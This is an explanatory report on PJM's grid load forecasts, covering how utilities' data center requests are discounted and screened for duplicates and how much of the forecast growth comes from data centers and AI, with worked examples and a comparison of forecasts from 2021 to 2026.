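Suppose a zone has a peak of 10,000 MW, of which 2,000 MW is data centers, and PJM expects data centers to reach 5,000 MW in ten years. PJM removes the 2,000 MW and models the other 8,000 MW, which might grow to 8,100 MW. It then adds the 5,000 MW for data centers, giving a forecast of 13,100 MW. If PJM left the existing data centers in the model, it would start from 10,000 MW, and adding 5,000 MW would give a forecast of more than 15,000 MW, which would count the existing 2,000 MW twice.

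PJM runs the model a second time with existing data centers left in the history and no large load adjustments. If that run gave 10,400 MW in the invented zone, PJM would report the 2,700 MW difference from the real forecast as the amount "above embedded". This amount measures the effect of treating data centers separately, which differs from their total demand (5,000 MW) and their growth (3,000 MW). PJM's tables give both the total demand and the amount above embedded.

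In zones with no data center history, PJM adds the accepted total. It does the same in the Baltimore zone, where a little double counting is possible because the zone has a small amount of existing data center demand.

PJM could also count new factories twice, because Moody's forecast of industrial output may already include them. For the 2025 forecast, PJM accepted an expansion at a metals plant in the Duke zone, in Ohio and Kentucky, after checking the plant's past demand to make sure the model would not project growth there as well. For the 2026 forecast, it turned down requests to add industrial demand in several zones, including AEP and Commonwealth Edison, because they overlapped with the economic data.

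## How does PJM decide which data centers to count?

PJM counts the data centers that utilities report to it, but reduces the figures for projects that may come late, use less power than requested or never open. In the 2026 forecast, PJM counted a project due before 2030 only if it had a binding commitment. It counted most later projects without one at half their likely demand or less. PJM introduced these rules after the 2025 forecast, which is where the 4.8 percent figure comes from.

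### From a developer's request to the forecast

A company that wants to build a data center applies to the local utility for service. The utility studies whether its lines can carry the extra load and what it would have to build. If the utility needs new transmission lines, PJM checks that they would not harm the rest of the grid. The utility and the company then agree on when the data center can connect. PJM's *Large Load Additions Pre-CIFP Education* (2025), a slide deck for its members, puts the process at about five years.

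PJM has no queue for new loads, where large customers would apply and wait their turn, so it relies on what utilities submit (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*, 2026). In November 2026 PJM proposed studying requests from large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). That would presumably give PJM its own record of who has asked for what.

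For now, the utility has to include the data center in its yearly submission. *Large Load Adjustment Request Timeline* (Mooney, 2026) gives the dates for the forecast due in January 2027. PJM sent utilities a spreadsheet of standard questions on 1 July 2026. Utilities that planned to submit had until 1 August to arrange secure file sharing and until 4 September to return the spreadsheet. On 29 September, twelve of them presented their figures to PJM's Load Analysis Subcommittee, and PJM scheduled its own presentation of the adjustments for 24 November.

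PJM generally considers requests that total at least 50 MW. Under *Manual 19*, PJM looks for public confirmation of a project, such as press coverage or a regulatory filing, and checks whether the utility has changed its financial forecast to reflect it.

PJM adds up the accepted projects in each zone, gives them an hourly pattern for weekdays and weekends in each month, and publishes totals by zone, so the forecast doesn't show individual data centers. PJM also posts a document from each utility explaining how the utility arrived at its figures.

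### The rules behind the 4.8 percent

PJM first wrote guidelines for these adjustments in late 2014, as Attachment B to *Manual 19*. By 2023 the requests had become larger and more numerous, and PJM called them "increasingly consequential". PJM (2023) proposed asking utilities for hourly data and a 15-year forecast of each adjustment, and having each utility present its request to the subcommittee with supporting documents. For the 2025 forecast, PJM also collected the figures on a standard template.

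These changes gave PJM better information but did not set a common standard for how certain a project had to be. PJM published its default discounts on 1 July 2025, more than five months after the 2025 forecast. In the 2026 forecast, PJM says that its new distinction between firm and non-firm projects lowered its large load adjustments for the next several years. The 2025 forecast therefore probably counted some near-term data centers that would not have qualified a year later.

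The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, a state agency that represents household utility customers, found that standards still varied widely in the fall of 2025. In a letter to PJM, *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025), it objected that PJM asked utilities about their contracts with data centers but did not require any particular terms. A "commitment" might therefore oblige a customer to pay for years of service at one utility but be easy to cancel at another. The agency has an interest in a lower forecast because its clients help pay for whatever PJM buys and builds. But PJM itself tightened the rules the following year, which makes the complaint about inconsistent contracts hard to dismiss.

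### Firm and non-firm projects

For the 2026 forecast, PJM sorted planned load into firm and non-firm. A project was firm if it had either of two commitments, which PJM's *Load Adjustment Request Implementation* (2025) defines:

- An electric service obligation is a customer's binding commitment to build and operate a facility that will use the forecast amount of electricity. It can be a contract or part of the utility's regulated terms of service, and it should include a commitment to pay the charges for the requested load.
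- A construction commitment is a utility's legal obligation to build the equipment needed to serve the customer. PJM also accepted evidence that the work was in the utility's capital plan.

The construction commitment is weaker evidence that a data center will open, because it binds the utility but may not bind the customer. A utility could include a substation in its capital plan for a developer who has paid little and can still withdraw.

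The document sets different requirements depending on how soon a project will come online. A project due online within three years needs one of the two commitments. For projects three to eight years out, PJM will consider those without a commitment if they have passed milestones such as securing a site or ordering equipment with long delivery times. Otherwise it discounts them. A utility can supply its own estimate, backed by evidence, of how many such projects will be built. If it does not, PJM assumes 50 percent. PJM does not expect utilities to know about specific projects more than eight years out, so it lets them extrapolate from the pace at which they expect to sign new agreements.

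PJM applied these rules a little more strictly. Its standard treatment was to count non-firm load as zero in every year before 2030, which excluded some projects more than three years away (Mooney, 2025, *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*). From 2030 on, PJM counted half of the non-firm load and in most zones reduced it further to fit national projections. Only firm projects could affect the capacity auctions.

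PJM also adjusted for how much power a data center will use once it opens. Developers request the most capacity a site might ever need, but few sites draw that much. PJM assumed demand would be 70 percent of requested capacity unless a utility could support a different figure. This seems reasonable, since Old Dominion Electric Cooperative, which supplies local cooperatives in Virginia, had data supporting about 73 percent, and Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative used about 70. PJM accepted a higher rate for AEP because the utility had historical data to justify it.

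A new data center's demand also rises gradually as its owner installs equipment. PJM assumed that reaching full demand would take at least 36 months from opening. Several utilities expected it to take longer. Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative used an average of four years, and Exelon's utilities, including Commonwealth Edison, used five or eight. If those longer periods are typical, the forecast shows demand arriving too early in zones where PJM relied on the three-year minimum, although the eventual total is unaffected.

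### A worked example

Suppose a developer requests 1,000 MW for a campus that will open at the start of 2028, in a zone where PJM applies its standard factors. Expected demand at full use is:

1,000 MW × 0.70 = 700 MW

If demand rises in three equal yearly steps, the campus reaches 233 MW in 2028, 467 MW in 2029 and 700 MW in 2030. PJM would count all of this if the project were firm. If it were non-firm, PJM would count nothing for the first two years and then half:

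700 MW × 0.50 = 350 MW

| Year | Requested capacity | Counted if firm | Counted if non-firm, before national scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1,000 MW | 233 MW | 0 |
| 2029 | 1,000 MW | 467 MW | 0 |
| 2030 | 1,000 MW | 700 MW | 350 MW |
| 2031 | 1,000 MW | 700 MW | 350 MW |

PJM then scales the 350 MW down to fit national projections. Mooney's summary does not give the factor. With a hypothetical factor of 0.8, the 1,000 MW request would add 280 MW to the forecast.

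The campus will probably draw either about 700 MW or nothing, and PJM's figure of 350 MW is an average of those two outcomes. That average works for a large group of projects if about half of them get built. But PJM's document does not derive the 50 percent from a record of past projects, so it is better to think of it as a cautious assumption than as a measured completion rate.

The table also shows why the 2026 forecast could be lower than its predecessor in the near term and still have a higher ten-year growth rate. An unsigned project adds nothing in 2029, when PJM excludes it, and 350 MW in 2030, when PJM counts it at a discount. The exclusion lowers only the early years of the forecast.

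### Exceptions for the largest zones

The two biggest exceptions to the standard discounts were in Dominion and AEP, the two zones that add the most data center demand.

According to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, Dominion Energy based its forecast mainly on how fast it had connected large customers in the past, rather than submitting a simple list of projects. Mooney found that the forecast never exceeded the total demand of projects with service agreements or construction commitments, so PJM classed all of it as firm. PJM also accepted Dominion's own use rates and ramp-up schedules after checking them against historical demand.

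The Maryland office was less satisfied. It pointed out that Dominion's request for the years after 2035 exceeded the demand of customers with full service agreements, which levels off after 2028. The two findings are compatible if construction commitments make up the difference. In that case, the certainty of Dominion's later growth depends on how reliable those commitments are, and the Maryland office could not tell from Dominion's submission how much money customers had at stake.

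AEP submitted non-firm projects, which had letters of agreement instead of binding contracts. PJM accepted their total without halving it because AEP had already reduced it to less than half the volume of requests it was receiving. But PJM lengthened the projects' ramps to match those of AEP's firm projects.

PJM applied its standard treatment to other parts of the Dominion zone. Rappahannock Electric Cooperative, for instance, had already halved its non-firm requests, and PJM scaled them down further. For the Exelon utilities, PJM treated every submitted project as firm because each had a construction commitment and a financial deposit. The only project in Duquesne Light's zone around Pittsburgh was non-firm, and PJM cut it by half.

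It is reasonable for PJM to prefer a utility's own records to a standard factor, especially for Dominion, which has connected more data centers than any other utility in the region. But this makes much of the forecast depend on two utilities' methods, which are harder for outsiders to check than a single rule for all utilities.

### How much PJM accepted

According to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, utilities requested adjustments to the 2026 forecast of 32,391 MW for 2028, 60,117 MW for 2030 and 81,463 MW for 2032, based on the demand they expected. The utilities put the facilities' capacity at about 86,000 MW in 2030, so their requests for that year were already roughly 30 percent below capacity on average before PJM began its review.

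Modo Energy, a firm that models battery revenues, reports in *Data centers define PJM's 2046 load forecast* that PJM accepted about 34 GW for 2030. That is 43 percent less than the utilities requested. This cut comes from the 50 percent discount, the national scaling and the limits on ramps and use rates. The requirement for firm commitments explains only the cuts in earlier years, because non-firm projects could count by 2030.

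The Maryland office found that the requests for 2030 were 83 percent higher than the 32,795 MW in the 2025 forecast. This probably exaggerates the change. The 2025 figure is the amount "above embedded", which leaves out much of the demand from existing data centers, while at least some of the new requests included existing sites. The New Jersey utility PSEG, for example, submitted existing and new projects together. Even so, requests for 60 GW were too large for PJM to accept without some outside check, since the region's record summer peak was then about 165 GW.

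### The check against national projections

PJM compared the requests with national forecasts of data center growth. It estimated that about 40 percent of US data centers were in its territory in 2025, and it reviewed material from the Financial Times, the research firm BNEF and the consulting firms Deloitte, BCG and McKinsey. It also used a commercial database of existing and planned data centers. Mooney reports that this evidence supported growth of up to about 30 GW in PJM between 2025 and 2030.

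The non-firm requests far exceeded what that limit would allow, so PJM scaled them down, but it did not scale down the firm ones. The 34 GW that PJM accepted for 2030 does not necessarily break the 30 GW limit, because the limit applies to growth from 2025 and the 34 GW may include data centers that were already running.

At a 40 percent share, 30 GW of growth in PJM would mean 75 GW nationally. The estimates that the Maryland office collected were lower:

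| Source | US growth by 2030 | PJM's part |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy, July 2025 | 50 GW | about 15 GW |
| Goldman Sachs, April 2024 | 47 GW | about 7 GW |
| 40 percent of the Department of Energy's US figure | 50 GW | 20 GW |

PJM could reach 30 GW if national growth were faster than these sources expected, or if PJM's share of it were larger. Mooney's summary suggests that the share might rise because utilities had reported so many firm projects. This makes the check less independent, because PJM was using national data to test the utilities' requests while also using those requests to help estimate its share of national growth. Still, the Goldman estimate was well over a year old by then, and forecasts of data center growth had been rising quickly, so the lower figures are not obviously better.

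The Maryland office also compared the utilities' requests with data center spending. It estimated that data centers cost about $30 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the 32 GW that utilities requested for 2028 would cost around $960 billion if all of it were new. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI were together on track to spend $325 billion on data centers nationwide in 2025, and PJM's territory alone would have needed about that much every year for three years. The comparison is rough because some of the 32 GW already existed and spending was growing, but it is a good reason to doubt that developers could have built everything on the utilities' lists by 2028.

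### Counting the same data center twice

A developer planning one data center may ask several utilities for service, because zoning, a weak local grid or opposition from neighbors can rule out any one site. An early request may also secure a better place on the grid. The Maryland office adds that developers shop around for subsidies and can use early requests to keep competitors away from good locations. Asking several utilities is a sensible way to reduce these risks and need not be deceptive.

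PJM can count the same data center more than once when it adds the utilities' requests together. Suppose a developer wants to build one 600 MW data center and asks three utilities in different zones for power. Each utility sees a real customer with a plausible plan, and a confidentiality agreement may stop it from sharing the details. PJM then receives requests for 1,800 MW, although the developer will build at most 600 MW.

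The rules for the 2026 forecast address duplicate requests only indirectly. A developer is less likely to sign binding contracts at three sites than to make three inquiries, so requiring firm commitments removes many duplicates from the early years. For later years, the standard factors would reduce each of the three requests to 210 MW (600 × 0.70 × 0.50), or 630 MW in total, while the one real data center would draw about 420 MW. Halving the requests exactly corrects for a developer who asks two utilities and is certain to build, but it is not enough for one who asks three, unless the national scaling removes the rest.

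Utilities also have little financial reason to look for duplicate requests. They earn a return on the transmission lines they build, and a large forecast can justify building more. Customers elsewhere in PJM also pay part of the cost of some of those lines. These incentives do not prove that utilities inflate their figures, which would require evidence on how past requests turned out, but they are a reason for PJM to do its own screening.

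For the forecast due in January 2027, utilities must ask each large customer without a firm commitment whether it has made overlapping requests, inside or outside PJM. If the customer doesn't answer, PJM counts this as evidence that the request is a duplicate. A utility that knows of duplicates has to report how many sites are involved, where they are and how many megawatts overlap. If it reports that a request may be a duplicate but leaves out those details, PJM removes the request.

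PJM then discounts duplicates in proportion to the number of sites or megawatts. In the example, each zone would get a third of the 600 MW, or 140 MW of demand after the 70 percent use factor. The total of 420 MW is correct, before any allowance for the chance that the developer builds nothing, but the forecast for each zone is wrong because one zone will need all 420 MW and the other two none. PJM can give more weight to a site that has permits or funding when the others do not, which should improve the zone forecasts as projects advance.

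PJM still depends on customers to answer honestly. It now requests more detailed data, including the owner and location of each facility, which should reveal some overlaps that customers don't disclose. A developer that applies through several differently named companies would be harder to spot.

### New rules for the January 2027 forecast

The questions about duplicates are part of a wider revision. In January 2026, PJM's board ordered more transparency, a role for the states and an outside review of the utilities' figures. PJM wrote the changes into a new edition of Attachment B, which took effect on 30 June 2026.

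The definition of "firm" is now stricter. A project needs an electric service obligation, a construction commitment or a long-term power supply contract. It also needs a financial commitment, such as collateral or an investment in infrastructure. A construction commitment counts only if the customer has contributed to the cost of construction. These requirements address the main weakness of the earlier definition, but PJM does not set a minimum financial commitment, so the strength of the commitment can still vary.

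Utilities also have to provide much more information. *Updated Large Load Adjustment Request Template* (Mooney, 2026) describes the new template, which has separate sheets for existing and planned customers. For a planned data center, PJM asks how likely the project is to go ahead, whether it has permits or faces local opposition, when it will open, and how much power it expects to use in its first month and at its peak. PJM also asks about deposits, contract length, minimum payments and exit fees. For an existing data center, it asks for demand in the first month of operation and in the most recent month, which will show how quickly demand grows after a data center opens.

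Utilities will update the same file the following year, so PJM can see which projects have been delayed, changed or removed. Where state law allows, utilities' confidentiality agreements with customers must let them share the information with PJM. PJM may reject or discount incomplete submissions.

Before submitting in September, each utility must give its state regulator a chance to comment. The regulator does not have to respond, and the utility does not have to follow its advice, but PJM receives both views. PJM will not publish the comments, although regulators can make them publicly at the subcommittee's meetings.

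PJM also hired the consulting firm Charles River Associates to make an independent forecast of data center demand, with a range of uncertainty around its central estimate. PJM adjusts each utility's total for ramps and use rates, then compares it with that range. If the total is within the range, PJM averages it with the consultant's central estimate and, if there is one, a figure that reflects the state regulator's comments. Otherwise, PJM leaves the utility's total out of the average.

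Suppose the consultant's central estimate for a zone is 4,000 MW, its range is 3,000 to 4,800 MW, and the regulator has not commented:

| Utility's total | PJM's result |
|---|---|
| 5,000 MW, above the range | 4,000 MW |
| 4,600 MW, within the range | 4,300 MW |
| 2,500 MW, below the range | 4,000 MW, or 2,500 MW if the utility prefers |

A utility that submits 5,000 MW ends up with less than one that submits 4,600 MW. This gives utilities a reason to avoid extreme requests, but they can't easily aim for the top of the range because they submit their figures before the consultant presents its forecast. Utilities can refuse an increase but not a cut, so the rule also constrains low requests less than high ones.

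PJM can now reduce firm load too, if it or the consultant finds limits such as equipment shortages. PJM also plans to compare past submissions with actual demand every spring and may use the results to adjust later requests.

Utilities had already lowered their large load forecasts by early November 2026, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). The stricter questions may be part of the reason, but canceled or delayed projects would have had the same effect.

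## How much of the growth comes from data centers, and how much from AI?

Data centers account for about 94 percent of the growth that PJM expects in its summer peak between 2024 and 2030, and probably around 90 percent over a full decade. Their share of the growth in net energy, which PJM expects to rise 4.8 percent a year, is harder to estimate but probably a little lower. Without new large loads, net energy would grow by roughly 0.2 to 1.3 percent a year. PJM does not separate AI from other computing, but a national estimate by its consultant implies that AI accounts for most data center growth.

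### Growth in the summer peak

Mills (2025), the chair of PJM's board, wrote in a letter that the summer peak in PJM's 2025 forecast grows by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, and that data centers account for approximately 30 GW of this. *The Next Decade in PJM* (Resor, Chavin and colleagues, 2026), a study for the trade group Advanced Energy United, calculates a share of 94 percent from these two numbers. Because Mills rounded both, the exact share could be from about 91 to 97 percent.

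Data centers account for a much smaller share of forecast growth nationally than in PJM. Grid Strategies counted 166 GW of forecast peak growth across the country over five years and linked roughly 90 GW of it, about 55 percent, to data centers.

Mills's figures stop at 2030, halfway through the decade covered by the 4.8 percent forecast. One way to extend them to 2035 is to look at zones where PJM added no large loads, because all the growth there comes from ordinary demand. In its 2025 forecast, PJM expected the summer peak to grow by 0.1 percent a year around Atlantic City, 0.2 percent on the Delmarva Peninsula and around Erie and Altoona, 0.4 percent around Washington, and 0.5 percent in the Jersey Central Power & Light zone.

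PJM's forecast peak for 2025 was about 154 GW, including about 8 GW of data centers. If the other 146 GW grew at those rates, ordinary demand would add this much by 2035:

- At 0.1 percent a year: 146 GW × (1.001^10 − 1) = 1.5 GW
- At 0.5 percent a year: 146 GW × (1.005^10 − 1) = 7.5 GW

Total peak demand grows by 55.8 GW, so new large loads would make up the other 48.3 to 54.3 GW, or 87 to 97 percent of the growth.

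Ordinary demand might grow faster in PJM's western zones, where industry uses 35 percent of the electricity, compared with 19 percent in the Mid-Atlantic. The Metropolitan Edison zone, around Reading and York in Pennsylvania, is also heavily industrial, and PJM expected its summer peak to grow by 1.4 percent a year without any large load adjustment. But if all ordinary demand grew that fast, it would add more than 10 GW by 2030, and Mills's figures leave only about 2 GW for that growth.

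In the 2026 forecast, large loads account for more than all of the growth in the first five years because other demand declines slightly. According to Modo Energy, PJM's large load adjustments grow by 35.1 GW between 2026 and 2031, while the summer peak grows by 34.6 GW. Over 20 years, Modo attributes 78 percent of the growth to large loads, or about 75 of 97 GW.

Large loads' share of the ten-year growth depends on when the growth after 2031 arrives. To fit Modo's figures, ordinary demand has to add about 22 GW between 2031 and 2046. At an even pace, it would be about 7 GW higher in 2036 than in 2026, and large loads would account for 59 of the 65.7 GW of total growth, or 90 percent. If large loads instead grew evenly after 2031, their share would be 74 percent. That is probably too low, because Modo describes data center additions as slowing after 2031, so more of them would come before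 2036.

A figure from PJM's board suggests a higher share. In July 2026 the board expected large loads to grow by about 70 GW by 2038, according to National Law Review's *PJM's Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026). The 2026 forecast implies that the total summer peak will grow by a little over 70 GW between 2026 and 2038. If the board was counting from 2026, large loads would make up around 95 percent of that growth.

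A few of these large loads are not data centers. The 2025 forecast included adjustments for a chip processing plant in the AEP zone, an electric vehicle battery plant in the Commonwealth Edison (ComEd) zone, a steel facility in the Duke zone and electrical equipment for ports in New Jersey. These projects add little to the regional total. Mills attributed about 30 GW to data centers, which leaves about 2 GW for everything else, including these projects.

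### Growth in net energy

The adjustments above are in gigawatts at the time of the summer peak. Converting them to energy takes one more assumption, the rate of use:

energy = demand at the peak × rate of use × 8,760 hours

The rate of use here is a data center's average demand over the year divided by its demand at the summer peak. Data centers run day and night but need more cooling in July than in January, so 90 to 100 percent seems a reasonable range. For the 2025 forecast, the lowest and highest estimates are:

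- 48.3 GW × 0.90 × 8,760 hours = 381,000 GWh
- 54.3 GW × 1.00 × 8,760 hours = 476,000 GWh

PJM expected net energy to grow by 495,264 GWh between 2025 and 2035, so large loads would account for 77 to 96 percent of the growth. The same method gives these results for the two forecasts:

| | 2025 forecast, 2025–2035 | 2026 forecast, 2026–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in summer peak | 55.8 GW | 65.7 GW |
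| Large loads' part | 48–54 GW (87–97%) | about 59 GW (90%) |
| Growth in net energy | 495,264 GWh | 581,554 GWh |
| Large loads' part | 381,000–476,000 GWh (77–96%) | 465,000–517,000 GWh (80–89%) |
| Yearly growth in net energy | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| Yearly growth without new large loads | 0.2–1.3% | 0.7–1.3% |

The range for the 2026 forecast is narrower only because it starts from a single peak estimate of 59 GW, so it is no more certain than the other range.

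The adjustments already include PJM's 70 percent use factor, so it does not belong in this calculation. Applying it again would lower the large load share of energy growth in the 2025 forecast to between 60 and 67 percent.

With data centers excluded, most of these estimates show more growth in annual energy use than in summer peak demand. That is plausible, because electric cars charging overnight and heat pumps running in January add to annual energy use without raising demand on a July afternoon.

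### What is left without large loads

Ordinary demand in the 2026 forecast falls by about 0.5 GW between 2026 and 2031 because efficient appliances and rooftop solar slightly more than offset growth in electric cars and the economy. A Dominion zone program that saves electricity by adjusting the voltage on local lines also lowers the peak.

After 2031, ordinary demand starts to rise by about 1.5 GW a year, or roughly 1 percent. The growing number of electric cars probably contributes to this, as does the peak's move toward the evening, when solar panels do less to reduce it.

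Electric heating could matter more in winter. In its 2025 forecast, PJM expected the winter peak around Atlantic City to grow by 2.4 percent a year, although it had added no large loads there and the summer peak was almost flat. The likely reason is New Jersey's electrification goal, because when PJM left the goal out of its 2026 forecast, the zone's winter growth dropped to 0.6 percent. Winter growth in the Jersey Central zone dropped from 3.9 to 2.1 percent, even though PJM had added data centers there since the 2025 forecast.

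Industry's contribution is hard to compare between the two forecasts because PJM counted the chip, battery and steel plants as large loads in the 2025 forecast but relied on economic data from Moody's to account for new factories in the 2026 forecast. Ordinary demand declines through 2031 even though it includes whatever industrial growth Moody's expects.

### Growth by zone

Data centers are still a small part of PJM's demand, and nearly all of those with demand records are in a few places. In a comparison of its large load forecasts with actual demand, PJM (2026) reported data center demand at the July 2025 peak for four zones, which adds up to about 8,200 MW. That is around 5 percent of a summer peak of 160 GW. The same report shows how PJM expects the distribution to change:

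| Zone | July 2025, measured | 2030 forecast | 2035 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion | 68.1% | 35.8% | 32.5% |
| AEP | 21.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |
| ComEd | 7.6% | 13.3% | 15.6% |
| PPL | no data | 12.9% | 9.1% |
| Public Service Electric & Gas | 3.1% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Nine other zones | no data | 12.0% | 15.4% |

Dominion's share falls by half because other zones grow faster from a low base. PJM accepted about 34 GW of large loads for 2030. At these shares, Dominion would have about 12 GW of that total, more than twice the 5.6 GW its data centers drew in July 2025. AEP would rise from 1.7 to 7.6 GW and ComEd from 0.6 to 4.5 GW. PPL's zone, which includes Allentown, Harrisburg and Scranton in Pennsylvania, would go from almost nothing to 4.4 GW.

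In PJM's 2026 forecast, summer peak demand also grows fastest in PPL's zone, at 6.4 percent a year over the first decade. Growth then slows, bringing the 20-year average down to 3.4 percent.

Growth in annual energy demand is also concentrated in a few zones. Modo calculates that by 2046, annual demand will grow by 173 percent in the Dominion zone, 142 percent in PPL's, 124 percent in AEP's, 121 percent in Dayton's and 100 percent in ComEd's. Dominion, AEP, ComEd and PPL together account for 74 percent of PJM's growth in annual demand over those 20 years.

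Energy use grows much more slowly in most other zones than in the region as a whole. The median zone's growth rate rose from 1.6 percent a year in the 2025 forecast to 2.5 percent in the 2026 forecast, still less than half the regional rate.

The spread of data centers to more zones probably explains much of that increase in the median. The median is the 11th of PJM's 21 zones. PJM added data center growth in ten zones in the 2025 forecast, so the median could still be a zone without any. In the 2026 forecast it added data center growth in 14, including the zone around Washington, where forecast summer peak growth rose from 0.4 to 2.0 percent a year. But a zone can have new data centers and still grow slowly. Baltimore's summer peak grows by only 0.4 percent a year in the 2026 forecast.

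### How much of the growth is AI?

PJM's adjustments cover data centers of every kind, including those that store company records, stream video and host websites, so an estimate of AI's share has to come from another source. Even so, headlines often call the growth AI-driven, as E&E News did with the 2026 forecast.

The most relevant one is by Charles River Associates, PJM's consultant for the January 2027 forecast. Stover and Patria (2026), in *PJM Data Center Capacity & Peak Demand Forecast*, divide national data center demand into AI training (the computing that builds a model), AI inference (the computing that runs a model when people use it) and everything else. These are their preliminary growth rates, before any limits on the supply of chips, materials and power:

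| Type of computing | Growth per year to 2032 | Growth per year after 2032 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-AI | 6% | 4% | Capacity keeps growing by the same amount each year as in 2015–2021 |
| AI training | 10% | −2% | Developers run out of public data, and chips become more efficient |
| AI inference | 75%, from a small base | 6% | People adopt AI as they adopted the internet, but faster |
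| All data centers | 17% | 3% | |

These rates imply a minimum for AI's share of the growth. Suppose national demand is 100 units in 2027. At 17 percent a year, it reaches 219 units in 2032, an increase of 119. Even if all 100 units in 2027 were non-AI computing, growth of 6 percent a year would add only 34 units. AI would have to account for the other 85, or 71 percent of the growth. If AI already made up half of demand in 2027, non-AI computing would add only 17 units, and AI's share of the growth would be 86 percent.

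AI's minimum share of the growth is lower over a longer period. In this forecast, non-AI computing grows faster than total data center demand after 2032, so AI's share of that demand falls. Extending the calculation to 2037 gives AI at least 59 percent of the growth over ten years, or 80 percent if AI made up half of demand at the start.

How far to trust these figures depends on the assumptions behind each type. For training, Stover and Patria estimate how much computation developers will need, convert it into a number of chips, and then add the power for the rest of the building. A 700-watt chip needs about 1,400 watts once servers and cooling are included. Chips get 34 percent faster each year but draw only 10 percent more power, so training can use less electricity even while the amount of computation rises. From about 2030 they assume that computation per model grows by 7.5 percent a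 year and the number of models by 11 percent:

1.075 × 1.11 × 1.10 ÷ 1.34 = 0.98

This is the 2 percent yearly decline in the table. The result depends heavily on the 7.5 percent figure. If computation per model grew by 20 percent a year instead, electricity for training would rise by about 9 percent a year. The 7.5 percent reflects an expectation that developers will exhaust public training data by around 2030. This could easily be wrong, since developers can train models on data they generate themselves.

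The inference forecast depends on how many people use AI and how heavily. Stover and Patria start from about 50 percent of people using AI personally in 2025 and 40 percent using it at work. They expect personal use to reach 90 percent around 2032 and work use to reach it around 2041. They assume each person's use will grow at the same rate as mobile internet traffic, a loose comparison. They also assume that 15 percent of AI use will run on people's own devices by 2029, and they exclude that share from the data center total.

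The non-AI estimate may be too low. Stover and Patria treat AI growth as starting in 2022 and project non-AI growth from the average yearly additions between 2015 and 2021. If demand for cloud storage or video has grown faster since then, their estimate leaves out the extra growth. However, AI would still be the main cause of growth through 2032 unless non-AI demand grew much faster than 6 percent a year.

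Applying the split to PJM also requires assuming that data centers there do the same mix of work as those nationwide. Stover and Patria start by assigning PJM a constant 35 percent of national data center demand, with no separate share for AI. If the mix is the same, AI accounts for at least 59 percent of PJM's data center growth over ten years. Data centers account for about 90 percent of peak growth, so AI accounts for at least 53 percent of the total (0.59 × 0.90), and probably well above that, because AI already uses a substantial part of data center power.

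AI's actual share in PJM could be higher or lower. Growth in northern Virginia may include more non-AI computing than the national average, because many services there need to be close to their users. The newer campuses in Ohio and Pennsylvania may lean more toward AI training, which doesn't need to be near users. Charles River Associates plans to use separate hourly demand patterns for different types of computing in each zone, which could eventually provide an estimate of AI demand specific to PJM.

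## How does it compare with PJM's earlier forecasts?

In January 2021, PJM expected net energy to grow by 0.3 percent a year over the next decade. The forecast rate reached 2.4 percent in January 2024 and doubled to 4.8 percent in January 2025. PJM first raised its forecast for Dominion's zone in Virginia, then for more of the region as data centers spread west and north. The 2026 forecast is lower than the 2025 forecast through 2032 and higher after that. Some headlines therefore called it a cut, even though the ten-year growth rate rose to 5.3 percent.

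### Six years of forecasts

The table gives the growth rate over each forecast's first ten years and the level PJM expected at the end of that period. The winter peak is for the winter that ends in that year.

| Forecast | Summer peak | Winter peak | Net energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, to 2031 | 0.3%, to 153,759 MW | 0.3%, to 135,568 MW | 0.3%, to 806,729 GWh |
| 2022, to 2032 | 0.4%, to 154,381 MW | 0.7%, to 141,516 MW | 0.8%, to 845,133 GWh |
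| 2023, to 2033 | 0.8%, to 160,971 MW | 1.0%, to 144,992 MW | 1.4%, to 909,622 GWh |
| 2024, to 2034, as first published | 1.7%, to 178,895 MW | 2.0%, to 164,824 MW | 2.4%, to about 1 million GWh |
| 2024, to 2034, as corrected | 1.6%, to 176,822 MW | 1.9%, to 163,069 MW | 2.3%, to 1,021,955 GWh |
| 2025, to 2035 | 3.1%, to 209,923 MW | 3.8%, to 198,175 MW | 4.8%, to 1,328,045 GWh |
| 2026, to 2036 | 3.6%, to 222,106 MW | 4.0%, to 204,650 MW | 5.3%, to 1,437,629 GWh |

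The figures for 2021 to 2023 come from PJM's reports because press accounts of those years conflict. Utility Dive gave the 2021 growth rate for the summer peak as 0.6 percent, but PJM (2021) gave it as 0.3 percent. Using the higher figure would make it seem that PJM lowered its growth rate in 2022, when PJM raised it slightly.

The 2024 forecast has two rows because PJM corrected it on 1 February 2024, a few weeks after publishing it. PJM's *Load Forecast Update* (2024) traces the correction to the electric vehicle forecast. The correction lowered the forecast summer peak for 2034 by about 2,000 MW.

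PJM extended its forecast from 15 to 20 years in 2025 to match a new federal rule on transmission planning, so long-term growth rates from different editions may cover different periods. The American Public Power Association compared summer peak growth of 2.0 percent a year over 20 years in the 2025 forecast with 1.6 percent over 15 years in the previous edition. This understates the change, because the 15-year rate in the 2025 forecast is 2.4 percent.

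Comparing forecasts for the same year is more useful, and all six editions cover 2036. The rounded figures below are interpolations that assume even growth between the years for which PJM's reports highlight a total. The last column shows how much each edition changed the previous edition's forecast of the summer peak five years ahead, the year PJM uses for its transmission study.

| Forecast | Summer peak in 2036 | Net energy in 2036 | Change to the peak five years ahead |
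|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 154,728 MW | 819,553 GWh | −2,209 MW (−1.5%) |
| 2022 | 156,700 MW | about 871,000 GWh | −249 MW (−0.2%) |
| 2023 | about 165,000 MW | about 940,000 GWh | +3,015 MW (+2.0%) |
| 2024, corrected | about 182,000 MW | about 1,062,000 GWh | +8,758 MW (+5.6%) |
| 2025 | about 212,000 MW | about 1,343,000 GWh | +16,010 MW (+9.5%) |
| 2026 | 222,106 MW | 1,437,629 GWh | −1,630 MW (−0.8%) |

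Over five years, PJM raised its forecast of energy use in 2036 by 75 percent and its forecast of peak demand that summer by 44 percent. Nearly half of each increase came in the 2025 forecast.

### Growth in Dominion's zone, 2021 to 2024

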